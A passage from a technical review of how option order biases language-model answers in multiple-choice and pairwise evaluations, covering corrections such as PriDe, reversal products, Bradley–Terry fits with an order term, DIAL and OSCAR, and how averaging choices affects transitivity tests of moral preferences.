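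With a sample of 5% of the questions, PriDe takes 1.15 times as many calls as asking every question once, and rotating every four-option question takes four times as many. The original tests covered 20 models from 2023 and earlier. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the researchers measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, as a standard deviation. PriDe lowered this by 5.6 percentage points on average and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while rotating every question lowered it by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated each distribution from 100 sampled answers.

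### With two options, the prior is the order effect

For a pair, the rotations are the two possible orders. In the earlier example, where the order effect b is 1, the model chooses the first option with probability 0.80 when wounding comes first and 0.65 when betrayal comes first. The geometric means for the two slots are 0.72 and 0.26, which rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. The log-odds of 0.73 are 1, which equals b.

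For a pair, the model's prior probability of choosing the first option is σ(b), and dividing out the prior subtracts b from the log-odds of that choice. PriDe therefore measures b on a few pairs in both orders and subtracts the average from the log-odds for all the other pairs.

PriDe averages the priors as probabilities rather than as log-odds. If b is 0.2 for one pair and 1.8 for another, the priors are 0.55 and 0.86. Their mean is 0.70, which corresponds to a correction of 0.87, whereas averaging the log-odds would give 1.

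### Two assumptions

PriDe assumes that the prior does not depend on which option each letter labels, and that the model's belief about each option stays the same when the order changes. If reading about a wounding first makes a desecration seem milder, as in the earlier example, the second assumption fails and the estimated prior includes part of that change.

PriDe also assumes that one average prior fits all questions. As evidence, the original paper reports that the estimates were stable whether they came from 2% or 20% of a test, and that a prior estimated on one school subject reduced the bias in another. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different, so the paper recommends re-estimating the prior when the type of question changes.

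If the order effect varies between pairs, subtracting its average can create flips. The table uses the two order effects above, 0.2 for the pair A and B, and 1.8 for the pair B and C. In both pairs, the model prefers the earlier letter by 0.4.

| First option – second option | Log-odds of the first | Choice | After subtracting 0.87 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | 0.60 | A | −0.27 | B |
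| B – A | −0.20 | A | −1.07 | A |
| B – C | 2.20 | B | 1.33 | B |
| C – B | 1.40 | C | 0.53 | C |

Before the correction, the model consistently chose A over B, and only its choice between B and C flipped. Afterwards, both choices flipped, one towards the second slot and the other towards the first. The flip rate rose from 50% to 100%, but the positional skew fell from 0.5 to 0 because the model now used both slots equally often. A measure of overall unevenness would therefore show no bias.

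PriDe also depends on each question having a single answer. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) adapted it to questions on which a model must select every correct option, by accepting all options whose probability exceeded a threshold. Dividing out the prior lowered the share of completely correct answers for all seven models they tested. For an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share fell from 14.7% to 8.9%. They note that it is unclear how to define the prior when several letters can be right. An evaluator who asks a model to mark every morally wrong act on a list would face the same problem.

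### What PriDe changes and what it leaves

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a correction they call the reversal product, which Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. This correction multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and picks the option with the largest product.

They ran 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark, and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. They estimated the priors on 5% of the questions and scored every method on the other 95%. The comparison below covers the benchmarks with four or ten options. It includes a form of batch calibration that divides each letter's probability by its average in the 5% sample.

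They also measured two practical consequences of option order. The placement range is the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when all the correct answers are moved to one letter, then another. The rate of rank reversals is the share of model pairs on a benchmark whose accuracy ranking changes when the options are rotated. In the table, the changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means over model-benchmark combinations.

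| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Placement range, points | Rank reversals | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 |
| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal | −43% | −46% | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 |

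PriDe and the reversal product narrowed the placement range by similar amounts. PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged but spread the answers to flipping questions more evenly over the letters, reducing the share for the letter that the prior favoured most from 34.9% to 22.8%. The reversal product mainly made answers flip less often. The placement range alone does not show this difference.

The flip rate barely changed under PriDe because 3.5% of all questions stopped flipping while 2.7% started flipping, as the choice between A and B did in the example above. Under the reversal product, 15.9% stopped and 0.9% started.

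If PriDe's assumptions held exactly, dividing out each question's prior would make the model choose the same answer in every order. The remaining flips are therefore evidence that the assumptions fail, although Ok and colleagues could not separate the effect of estimation error from that of priors that differ between questions. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, had already objected that such methods apply the same correction under every order and so cannot ensure consistent answers. In their tests, as Ok and colleagues report, PriDe made accuracy more even across the letters but increased the variation in each option's probability between orders.

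The estimated prior captures a real preference. When Ok and colleagues divided it out, the skew fell by about 36% and accuracy rose by 0.5 points. When they shuffled the prior's letters before dividing it out on the same data, the skew rose by about 34% and accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The flip rate matters when researchers compare models because changes in accuracy between rotations can reverse the models' ranking. A model's accuracy can change between two rotations by at most its flip rate, since a question that never flips is either right in both or wrong in both. With PriDe, about as many questions flipped as before, and pairs of models swapped accuracy ranks just as often.

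Using both methods narrowed the placement range from 16.7 points to 5.3, more than either did alone, but did not reduce rank reversals any further. Applying PriDe and then batch calibration, which both correct for the prior, had little benefit. The placement range was 7.7 points, and the flip rate fell by only 1%.

### Why reversal cancels some letter preferences

Reversing four options moves the content under A to D and the content under B to C. Multiplying an option's probabilities from the two orders therefore also multiplies the priors for its two letters, either A and D or B and C. With the earlier prior of 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, an option at either end gets a factor of 8 × 1 = 8 and an option in the middle gets 4 × 2 = 8, so the prior no longer favours any option.

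In the first order of the earlier example, the model picked betrayal. The products for betrayal, wounding, theft and desecration are in the ratio 9 : 16 : 4 : 1, the squares of the beliefs, so wounding now has the largest product. The prior cancels in this way whenever it falls by the same factor at each letter from A to D.

A preference for the outer letters does not cancel. If the prior is 2 : 1 : 1 : 2, an option under A or D gets a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, while one under B or C gets 1 × 1 = 1. In the first order, betrayal is under A and wounding is under B. Their products are proportional to 9 × 4 = 36 and 16 × 1 = 16, so betrayal wins. In the fourth order, wounding is under A and wins, so the answer still changes with the order.

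Any preference over four letters, measured in log-odds and with its mean removed, is a sum of three patterns:

| Pattern | A | B | C | D | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front over back | + | + | − | − | Cancels |
| Alternating | + | − | + | − | Cancels |
| Outer over inner | + | − | − | + | Remains |

If a model prefers only the letter A, averaging over the original and reversed option orders removes only part of that bias. The remaining bias favours A and D equally over B and C.

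Ok and colleagues tested this by adding known letter preferences to models' scores on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding a front-to-back or alternating preference changed none of the reversal product's answers, but an outer-letter preference had almost its full effect on them. PriDe largely removed every kind of preference they added. On four-option questions, the part of the models' own preferences that reversal cannot remove had, on average, about half the standard deviation of the whole. This helps to explain why the reversal product only partly reduced the skew and why adding PriDe improved the result.

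### Stable but wrong answers

The reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but it also added 6.2 points to the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation. Among questions whose answers stopped changing between rotations, about 39% ended up with a wrong answer. PriDe alone raised the share of consistently wrong answers by only 0.3 points, and PriDe followed by reversal raised it by 6.6.

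Combining the orders mostly exposed wrong answers that the model already favoured. About nine in ten of the newly stable wrong answers were the option it had chosen most often across the orders. On about two in five of these questions, the model had been wrong in every rotation before the correction but had moved between different wrong options.

A lower flip rate is therefore not evidence of better answers, and for moral comparisons researchers cannot check accuracy alongside it.

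### What carries over to pairs

With two options, reversing the order is the same as swapping them. For this reason, Ok and colleagues left two-option benchmarks out of the comparison with the reversal product, so the 42% fall in the flip rate does not apply to pairs. For pairs, the product's flip rate is zero by construction except for exact ties, as it is with averaging.

For pairs, the reversal product also picks the same winner as averaging the log-odds. However, if the evaluator rescales the products to add up to 1, the resulting log-odds are twice that average, as they are with the swap-consistency filter. Wei and colleagues tested the product with GPT-3.5 on Winogrande, where each question has two options. The swap changed 40.5% of the answers, and the product raised accuracy from 54.5% to 59.1%.

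The benefit of combining PriDe with reversal does not carry over to pairwise judgments. Two options have no inner and outer letters, so swapping them already cancels any constant preference for a letter. Subtracting PriDe's estimate first changes nothing, and the same is true of contextual calibration.

PriDe alone can help when an evaluator shows most pairs only once. Zheng and colleagues tested it on four sets of answer pairs as a baseline for their training method. The table gives the flip rate before and after the correction.

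| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% → 53.8% | 65.2% → 83.8% | 77.4% → 30.9% | 68.5% → 47.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7% → 33.3% | 54.5% → 51.2% | 29.8% → 27.4% | 26.2% → 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.6% → 13.9% | 37.9% → 36.5% | 14.9% → 13.3% | 15.7% → 11.8% |

The largest reduction was for Llama on PreferenceBench, where its bias was almost entirely one-sided. Dividing the published unevenness in accuracy between the two labels by the flip rate gives a skew of 0.50, the highest possible value, before the correction and about 0.17 after it. Subtracting a constant can prevent many flips when nearly all of them favour the same slot. The remaining 31% shows that one constant did not fit all pairs.

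On JudgeBench, the correction increased Llama's flip rate. The accuracy reported before the correction is too low for every answer to have been valid, so unusable answers may account for part of this increase.

Training can also reduce selection bias. Zheng and colleagues reward a model for giving the same verdict in both orders. Guda and colleagues use no labelled data and penalize differences in an option's probability between orders.

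The newest models may have little letter preference to remove on factual questions. Ok and colleagues gave three closed models the same MMLU questions in different orders and also repeated one order.

| Model | Answers changed by repeating | Answers changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only one of the three models for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the question. A conservative test found no positional skew in any of the models. An evaluator who estimated a letter prior for them from single answers would mostly measure random variation. These results may not hold for moral comparisons, where the options are often closer.

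For seven wrongs, an evaluator could show five of the 21 pairs in both orders and the other 16 once, which takes 26 calls instead of 42. If the five estimates of b are all near 1, subtracting 1 from the other pairs is reasonable. If they range from 0.2 to 1.8, subtracting a single constant can reverse the verdict on any pair with a small gap, and it is worth making the 16 extra calls to measure b on every pair.

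## Fitting the order effect together with the ranking

Contextual calibration and PriDe first estimate the order effect, then subtract it. An evaluator can instead estimate b and the options' scores together from all the answers. Davidson and Beaver made this possible in 1977 by adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, compare the order effect to home advantage in sport.

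### The likelihood

With option i shown first and option j second, the log-odds of choosing the first are, as before:

η = sᵢ − sⱼ + b

Let y be 1 if the answer was the first option and 0 if it was the second. The evaluator looks for the scores and the b that make the recorded answers most probable, which means maximizing the log-likelihood, a sum over all prompts:

log L = Σ [y η − log(1 + e^η)]

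If the evaluator has token probabilities, y can be the choice probability itself. Only score differences matter, so the evaluator fixes the sum of the scores at zero.

At the maximum, as Butler and Whelan note, each option has as many wins as the fitted equation predicts, and so does the first slot. Matching the first slot's wins sets b. The prediction takes the scores into account, so b does not rise merely because stronger options often stood first. Standard software can do the fitting. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes the BradleyTerry2 package, which has an option for an order effect or home advantage.

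With seven wrongs, the evaluator has to estimate six free scores and b. Showing each of the 21 pairs once, in random order, gives 21 answers for these seven unknowns, so the evaluator can use the surplus to check how well the equation fits.

In the original Bradley–Terry model, the best estimates are infinite whenever the options split into two groups and one group won every comparison with the other. Single verdicts at temperature 0 often have this pattern when there are few options, because the top option in a perfect ranking never loses. In the earlier example with b = 1, the option shown first wins in all six prompts at temperature 0, so the estimate of b grows without limit and the verdicts contain no information about the scores. Using choice probabilities, or repeated answers at temperature 1, usually avoids the problem.

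### When the answers determine b

Suppose an evaluator always shows wounding (A) first, compares it with betrayal (B) and desecration (C), and never compares B with C. In the earlier example, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.4 against B and 1.8 against C. Every row of this table predicts exactly those two values.

| Assumed b | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | A, B, C |
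| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | A, B, C |
| 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | B, A, C |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | B, C, A |

Wounding could be the worst of the three or the mildest. More answers in this layout would not show which, because the first option is always wounding.

Cai and colleagues prove that the answers determine b exactly when the comparisons connect all the options and at least one loop of comparisons has a nonzero total. A loop goes from option to option and returns to its start. Its total is the number of steps that leave an option shown first minus the number that leave an option shown second. The score gaps cancel around the loop, which leaves b multiplied by the total.

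A pair shown in both orders is a loop of two steps with a total of 2. But if a study compares harmful acts only with harmless but disgusting ones, and always shows the harmful act first, every loop has a total of zero. The evaluator then cannot separate b from the gap between the two groups, however many acts the study includes.

Some layouts that show each pair only once do satisfy the rule. One evaluator in the earlier example showed A–B, B–C and C–A, and recorded log-odds of 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2. The three gaps sum to zero, so the log-odds sum to 3b = 3.0, and the fit recovers both b = 1 and the correct ranking. But a language model with no order effect and a real cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, could give the same log-odds. The fit would again return b = 1 and the ranking A, B, C. Swapping the order of a pair distinguishes the two cases. When shown B–A, the model with the order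 effect chooses B with log-odds of 0.6, and the model with the cycle with log-odds of −1.4.

With one fixed layout, the evaluator either cannot estimate b or can do so only by assuming that the scores are additive. To estimate b without that assumption, the evaluator has to vary the order within pairs.

### A shift from the mean first-slot probability

*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* takes a shortcut. It treats each comparison as an "expert" on one score gap, multiplies the experts' probability distributions together, and picks the scores with the highest product. If the experts have the logistic form, this amounts to maximizing the likelihood above with choice probabilities as y. Instead of fitting b, the method computes it from the mean probability p̄ of choosing the first option:

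shift = log [p̄ / (1 − p̄)]

The mean was 0.78 for Llama2-7B, a shift of 1.27, and 0.51 for Mistral-7B, a shift of 0.04. Correcting for the shift greatly improved Llama's rankings and barely changed Mistral's. Corrected comparisons in a single order did about as well as comparisons in both orders. They often did better when there were few comparisons, probably because the calls covered more pairs.

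The shortcut assumes that two randomly drawn texts have an expected score gap of zero, so it needs a random or balanced order. In the example of three wrongs, it gives a shift of 0.93 from the six counterbalanced prompts, close to the true value of 1. If the evaluator always shows the worse wrong first, the shortcut gives a shift of 1.52, and the fitted gap between wounding and desecration shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.09. Fitting b together with the scores gives a shift of 1 in both cases. *Who can we trust?* (2026) still uses the product-of-experts likelihood, but warns that uncorrected probabilities from one order can make this likelihood unreliable.

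### DIAL and one-sided display

DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, gives each judge its own scores and its own b. They fitted it to more than 410,000 judgments by 21 judges, who saw every pair in both orders. The estimates of b varied widely in size and sign, and broadly followed how often each judge's verdicts flipped. DIAL then combines the judges' scores and adjusts them towards a few human verdicts. A study of a language model's own moral preferences would stop before that adjustment.

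To test the order term, Cai and colleagues took the five judges most sensitive to order, kept all their judgments in one order, and discarded 95% of those in the other. They measured how well the scores predicted human verdicts that the fit had not used. A fit that ignored order and pooled the judges became markedly worse, while DIAL remained stable. Adding eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of content, further worsened the fits without an order term but had little effect on DIAL. DIAL also remained stable on Chatbot Arena when they discarded all the swapped judgments, which is possible because many loops of three or more comparisons still had totals other than zero.

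They also simulated judges whose order effect varied from pair to pair, although the fit assumed one b per judge. As the standard deviation of this variation rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. But the variation was random and averaged zero for each judge, and the simulation had 20,000 model judgments and 800 human ones. An order effect that is systematically larger for grave wrongs than for trivial ones could distort the ranking more, especially with 42 prompts.

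### OSCAR and the terms it adds

OSCAR, the model of Liu and colleagues, uses one set of scores for all judges and gives each judge a sensitivity g, which measures how strongly the judge responds to a score gap:

log-odds of choosing the first = g (sᵢ − sⱼ) + b + m L + f F

L is the difference between the two answers' log lengths, in standard deviations. F is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Each judge has its own b, m and f. Including b also avoids the loss of sensitivity that remains after averaging over both orders.

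Liu and colleagues tested the terms on 65,208 judgments from four datasets. The table gives the log loss on judgments left out of the fit. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the fit gave to the actual answer, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Scores and sensitivity | Adding length only | Adding order only | Full OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.622 | 0.482 | 0.481 |
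| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.437 | 0.436 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.609 | 0.529 | 0.522 |

The order term alone lowered the loss by 14% to 23%, which is nearly all of OSCAR's improvement. This shows that order helps predict a judge's answers. It is weaker evidence that the scores are better, because a fit can predict order-driven answers well and still rank the options wrongly.

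Liu and colleagues compared the MT-Bench scores with 1,689 human votes. Adding the order term moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place among the six models, and the whole ranking then matched the one from the human votes. The term improved predictions of individual human votes only slightly, lowering the log loss from 0.569 to 0.560.

An uneven display order can produce such a change at the top. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found that claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first in the MT-Bench data they used, while llama-13b had the opposite imbalance. A judge that favours the second slot would therefore overrate claude-v1. They estimated an average b of −0.165, which suggests a preference for the second slot, but the 95% interval they report (−0.253 to 0.076) includes zero. Their evidence that order effects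 differ between judges is more convincing than their conclusion that judges in general favour the second answer.

### A single scale imposes a ranking

All these fits except DIAL's use the same scores for every judge. All of them, including DIAL's, assume that a judge's order effect b is the same for every pair. An evaluator who has judgments in both orders can check this assumption pair by pair.

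The assumption of a single scale has a more serious consequence for moral comparisons. Scores cannot represent a cycle, so the fit returns a ranking whatever the answers were. Suppose a language model has no order effect and its preferences form a cycle: in log-odds, it prefers A to B by 0.6, B to C by 0.6 and C to A by 0.3. The fitted scores are about 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which rank the wrongs A, B, C. The fit therefore predicts that the model will pick A over C 55% of the time, although the model picks C 57% of the time.

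A fitted ranking is therefore not evidence that the choices were transitive. The fit's errors are more informative, and an evaluator can assess them by comparing the fit with a second one that has a free preference for each pair and the same b. For seven wrongs shown in both orders, that means 21 preferences instead of six free scores. If the second fit predicts the answers better only by an amount that sampling noise could explain, a single scale is adequate. If the improvement is clearly larger, the scale is wrong, but the choices may still be transitive, because a scale also requires the gaps between scores to add up. Wasson and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the choice probabilities against conditions for transitivity without fitting scores first.

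### Features that move with the option

OSCAR's family effects also can't always be separated from differences in candidate quality. Suppose two candidate models come from different families, and there is one judge from each family. If both judges always split their choices evenly, the candidates may be equally good, or one may be better while each judge's family effect exactly offsets the difference. Liu and colleagues show that no comparison by these two judges can distinguish these explanations. Adding a judge from a third family could make it possible to tell them apart.

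Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a more general result for any fixed feature of an option, such as its length. Let xᵢ be the feature's value for option i, and c the log-odds that one unit of it adds:

η = sᵢ − sⱼ + c (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

Now add δxᵢ to each option's score and subtract δ from c, for any number δ:

(sᵢ + δxᵢ) − (sⱼ + δxⱼ) + (c − δ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + b = sᵢ − sⱼ + c (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

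The log-odds are unchanged, so every prediction is too. The answers can determine b and the sum s + cx for each option, up to a common constant, but not how much of that sum comes from merit and how much from the feature. The order effect can be separated from merit because either option in a pair can be shown first, whereas an option's length is the same in both positions.

To show that more data would not help, Xu and colleagues fixed c at different values, refitted everything else each time, and recorded the highest log-likelihood. In each of the 48 pools of answers, judged by four models, this maximum was the same to four decimal places for every value of c they tried. The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

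Software may still print a value for c, because it adds a penalty on large values or a prior distribution. The penalty then determines that value by treating any part of an option's apparent quality that rises with length as bias. This works when length is unrelated to quality. In pools that Xu and colleagues built that way, correcting for elaborate wording raised the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, where people rated longer summaries higher, the same kind of correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. A majority vote over both orders did not change the bias towards elaborate answers, with a share of 61% with and without the vote.

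OSCAR's length term is easier to separate from the scores, because a chatbot's answers vary in length across prompts while its score stays the same. A moral vignette normally has only one wording, and so only one length.

Xu and colleagues propose paired rendering as a remedy. The evaluator writes a terse and an elaborate version of each option and gives both the same score in the fit. When the two versions are compared with each other, the score cancels and the log-odds depend only on c and b. With eight pairs of versions, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 within one unit of the best c, so some values of c made the data about 49,000 times as probable as others. With 40 pairs, it varied by 172.7.

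They also propose comparing the corrected and uncorrected scores with trusted labels, and using the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the labels at least as well. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials per label budget. To get such labels for moral comparisons, however, the evaluator would have to decide in advance which wrongs are worse.

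### Vivid wording in moral vignettes

Suppose the desecration is described more vividly than the other two wrongs, and this raises its score from 0 to 0.6, above the betrayal's 0.4. Averaging over both orders gives the ranking wounding, desecration, betrayal, and so does a fit with b, because both methods remove the order effect but not the effect of the wording. If the wording makes the desecration seem worse, asking which act is more acceptable does not help either, because the model will also find the desecration less acceptable.

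Paired rendering can measure the effect of vividness. The evaluator writes a plain version of the desecration and compares both versions with the wounding, in both orders. The averaged log-odds of choosing the desecration are −0.2 for the vivid version and −0.8 for the plain one, a difference that accounts for the missing 0.6. Doing this for all seven wrongs takes 14 texts, which form 84 pairs of different wrongs, or 168 prompts in both orders. Testing only a few wrongs takes fewer prompts but requires assuming that vividness adds the same amount to the others.

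Wasson and colleagues' data illustrate the need for this. Each of their six sets has one vignette for each kind of violation, so the score for sanctity within a set also depends on how one sentence is worded. Both the wording and the severity of the violations change between sets.

The effect of wording seems to depend on the kind of edit. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models by asking who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts. Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than repeating the question might, while shifting the point of view changed 24.3%. The models judged single stories, so the rates may differ for pairs.

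The two versions must also describe the same wrong. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes this a condition for any rewording, since otherwise a changed answer could be a reasonable response to a changed case. This condition is hard to meet when the versions differ in vividness. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds details such as "terrified screams" to dilemmas while keeping the physical consequences the same. But screams are evidence of suffering, so a model that then judges the act more harshly may be responding to a morally relevant fact. Paired rendering would measure the size of that response without showing whether it was a bias.

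## How the choice of aggregation changes the cycles found

Fitting one score per option always produces a ranking, even if the answers contain cycles, so a test for cycles has to use the choice probabilities themselves. An evaluator who has shown every pair in both orders has two probabilities per pair, one for each order. Testing each order separately can find more or fewer cycles than testing the average. The result also depends on the measure of transitivity.

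### What each measure responds to

Let P(AB) be the probability of choosing A over B. A cycle count depends only on which side of one half each probability lies, so 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, P(AC) is too. If there are no exact ties, a set of options meets this condition when it contains no cycles.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(AC) to be at least as large as the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). It can therefore fail without a cycle, when the preference for A over C is too weak. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. The paper shows that pooling people with different fixed rankings can produce exactly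 these figures, even if each person always chooses according to their own ranking.

The mixture model of transitive orders applies the same idea to a single chooser, who draws a ranking at random for each answer. For any three options, it requires:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

In a single ranking, each of the three probabilities is 0 or 1. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, and the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In any other ranking, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the total is at most 1. The total for a mixture is an average of these totals, so it cannot exceed 1 either.

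This inequality permits weak cycles. If a model draws the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, P(AB) and P(BC) are 2/3 and P(AC) is 1/3. The choices form a cycle, but the total is exactly 1, which the inequality allows. Checking the inequality for every triple, in every order, is a complete test of the mixture model only when there are at most five options. Wasson and colleagues had seven wrongs to compare, so they used a program to search for weights on all 5,040 rankings that would reproduce the 21 choice probabilities.

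Soft deviation scores measure the size of a violation. Xu and colleagues average how far the three probabilities in a triple are from their Bradley–Terry predictions. Chawla and colleagues average how far P(AC) falls below the minimum that strong transitivity requires, counting zero when it meets that minimum.

The table applies the measures to four triples. The last column gives the P(AC) that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two probabilities.

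| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle total | Predicted P(AC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Fails | Fails | 0.80, holds | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Holds | Fails | 1.20, fails | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Holds | Fails | 0.80, holds | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Holds | Holds | 0.30, holds | 0.69 |

The first two rows show that weak transitivity and the mixture model can each hold where the other fails. The last row meets every condition but still has a positive deviation score under the Bradley–Terry measure. Xu and colleagues found a milder case. Averaged over all questions, GPT-4-Turbo as a judge preferred its own answers to GPT-4o's 50% of the time, and GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that it would prefer its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but it did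 so 72% of the time. This deviation shows that the log-odds were not additive, which is not evidence of a cycle in the preferences.

### Ties and missing pairs

If each of the three pairs among A, B and C can end in a win, a tie or a loss, there are 27 possible patterns. Thirteen of them are rankings, with ties allowed. Of the other 14, only two are cycles, and the remaining 12 contain at least one tie, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

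A study that counts all 14 as violations can find violations in choices that fit a ranking perfectly. Suppose a model has P(AB) = P(BC) = 0.52 and P(AC) = 0.54, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for two equal score gaps. If the evaluator treats probabilities from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties, the first two pairs are ties and the third is a win, and this combination counts as a violation.

Exact ties can make two versions of weak transitivity disagree. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and A ties with C. The ranking A, B, C contradicts no majority, so the triple passes if the evaluator asks only whether such a ranking exists. It fails if the evaluator requires the condition to hold for every arrangement of the options. C is chosen over A at least half the time, and A over B, so C should be chosen over B at least half the time, but it never is. Wasson and colleagues define the condition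 in the first way and test it in the second. This hardly matters for their token probabilities, which are almost never exactly one half, but it matters a great deal when the model gives a single verdict in each presentation order, because a pair whose verdict flips with the order then averages to exactly one half.

A missing pair makes most tests easier to pass. A cycle count loses every triple that contains the pair, and a search for a mixture has one fewer probability to reproduce. A soft deviation score averages only the remaining triples, which may be the easier ones. Chawla and colleagues discard answers they cannot parse. When only one order of a pair has usable answers, their order-balanced average uses that order alone, so the pair stays in the test with its full order effect.

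### Three examples

In the table, the first order shows the option with the earlier letter first, and the second order reverses every pair. Each cell lists P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC), followed by the ranking or cycle they form.

| Example | First order | Second order | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.60: A, B, C | 0.40, 0.90, 0.10: B, C, A | 0.65, 0.75, 0.35: cycle | 0.71, 0.79, 0.29: cycle |
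| 2 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.40: cycle | 0.45, 0.45, 0.90: cycle | 0.525, 0.525, 0.65: A, B, C | 0.53, 0.53, 0.71: A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 1.00: A, B, C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.12: cycle | 0.95, 0.95, 0.56: A, B, C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.998: A, B, C |

In the first example, each order gives a ranking but the average gives a cycle. If coming first helps both options of a pair equally, the log-odds mean is the model's preference, so the cycle is real and the order effects had hidden it. But the order may instead change how the model compares the options, in which case the model has one ranking in each order and the cycle describes neither. Two probabilities per pair are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They do rule out a constant order effect acting on a ranking, since averaging would have removed the effect and left the ranking. The order effects here are 1.3, −0.9 and 1.3.

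In the second example, testing each order separately gives two cycles that run in opposite directions, but averaging the orders gives a ranking. If coming first helps both options equally, order alone causes both cycles. However, 0.525 lies just inside the tie band described above, so an evaluator who uses that band would count the arithmetic means as two ties and a win, and still record a violation.

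The third example starts from log-odds of 3, 3 and 6, which fit a single scale exactly, and adds an order effect of 8 to the pair A–C only. The model almost always picks A when A comes first and picks it 12% of the time when it comes second, so the arithmetic mean gives P(AC) = 0.560. Both averages give the ranking A, B, C, because they always give the same winner in each pair. But the triangle total for the arithmetic mean is 0.953 + 0.953 − 0.560 = 1.346, which breaks the inequality. The log-odds mean restores P(AC) to 0.998 and the total to 0.91. An evaluator who used the arithmetic mean would conclude that no mixture of rankings fits the model, although its underlying preferences come from one scale.

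Such a failure can arise only if at least one order already fails to fit the mixture model. If both orders fit a mixture of rankings, drawing from the two mixtures with equal probability reproduces their arithmetic mean, so the mean fits too. Wasson and colleagues point out that arithmetic averaging preserves a fit in this way, and that it can also produce one when one or both orders don't fit.

Averaging the two presentation orders can produce a perfect fit that reveals nothing about a model's preferences. For example, if a model always picks the first option and the evaluator shows it A–B, B–C and C–A, its choices form a cycle with probability 1 and a triangle total of 2. Reversing all three pairs gives the opposite cycle. The arithmetic mean of the two orders is one half for every pair, which an equal mixture of any ranking and its reverse fits perfectly.

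Log-odds averaging has no such guarantee. Suppose the probabilities are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.50 in one order and 0.50, 0.99 and 0.50 in the other. Each order has a triangle total of 0.99, and so does the arithmetic mean. With the log-odds mean, the first two probabilities are each 0.91 and the total is 1.32. An evaluator who tests the mixture model should therefore run the test on both averages and explain any disagreement.

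### Why a single order is not a control

Chawla and colleagues tested whether violations of strong transitivity came from pooling different prompts. They had seven open models compare items in four sets of 50, using four wordings and both orders, and repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The violations were still larger than a single scale with independent noise would produce. On a factual task, comparing city populations, the median excess in the average shortfall ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B to 0.063 for OLMo 3 7B.

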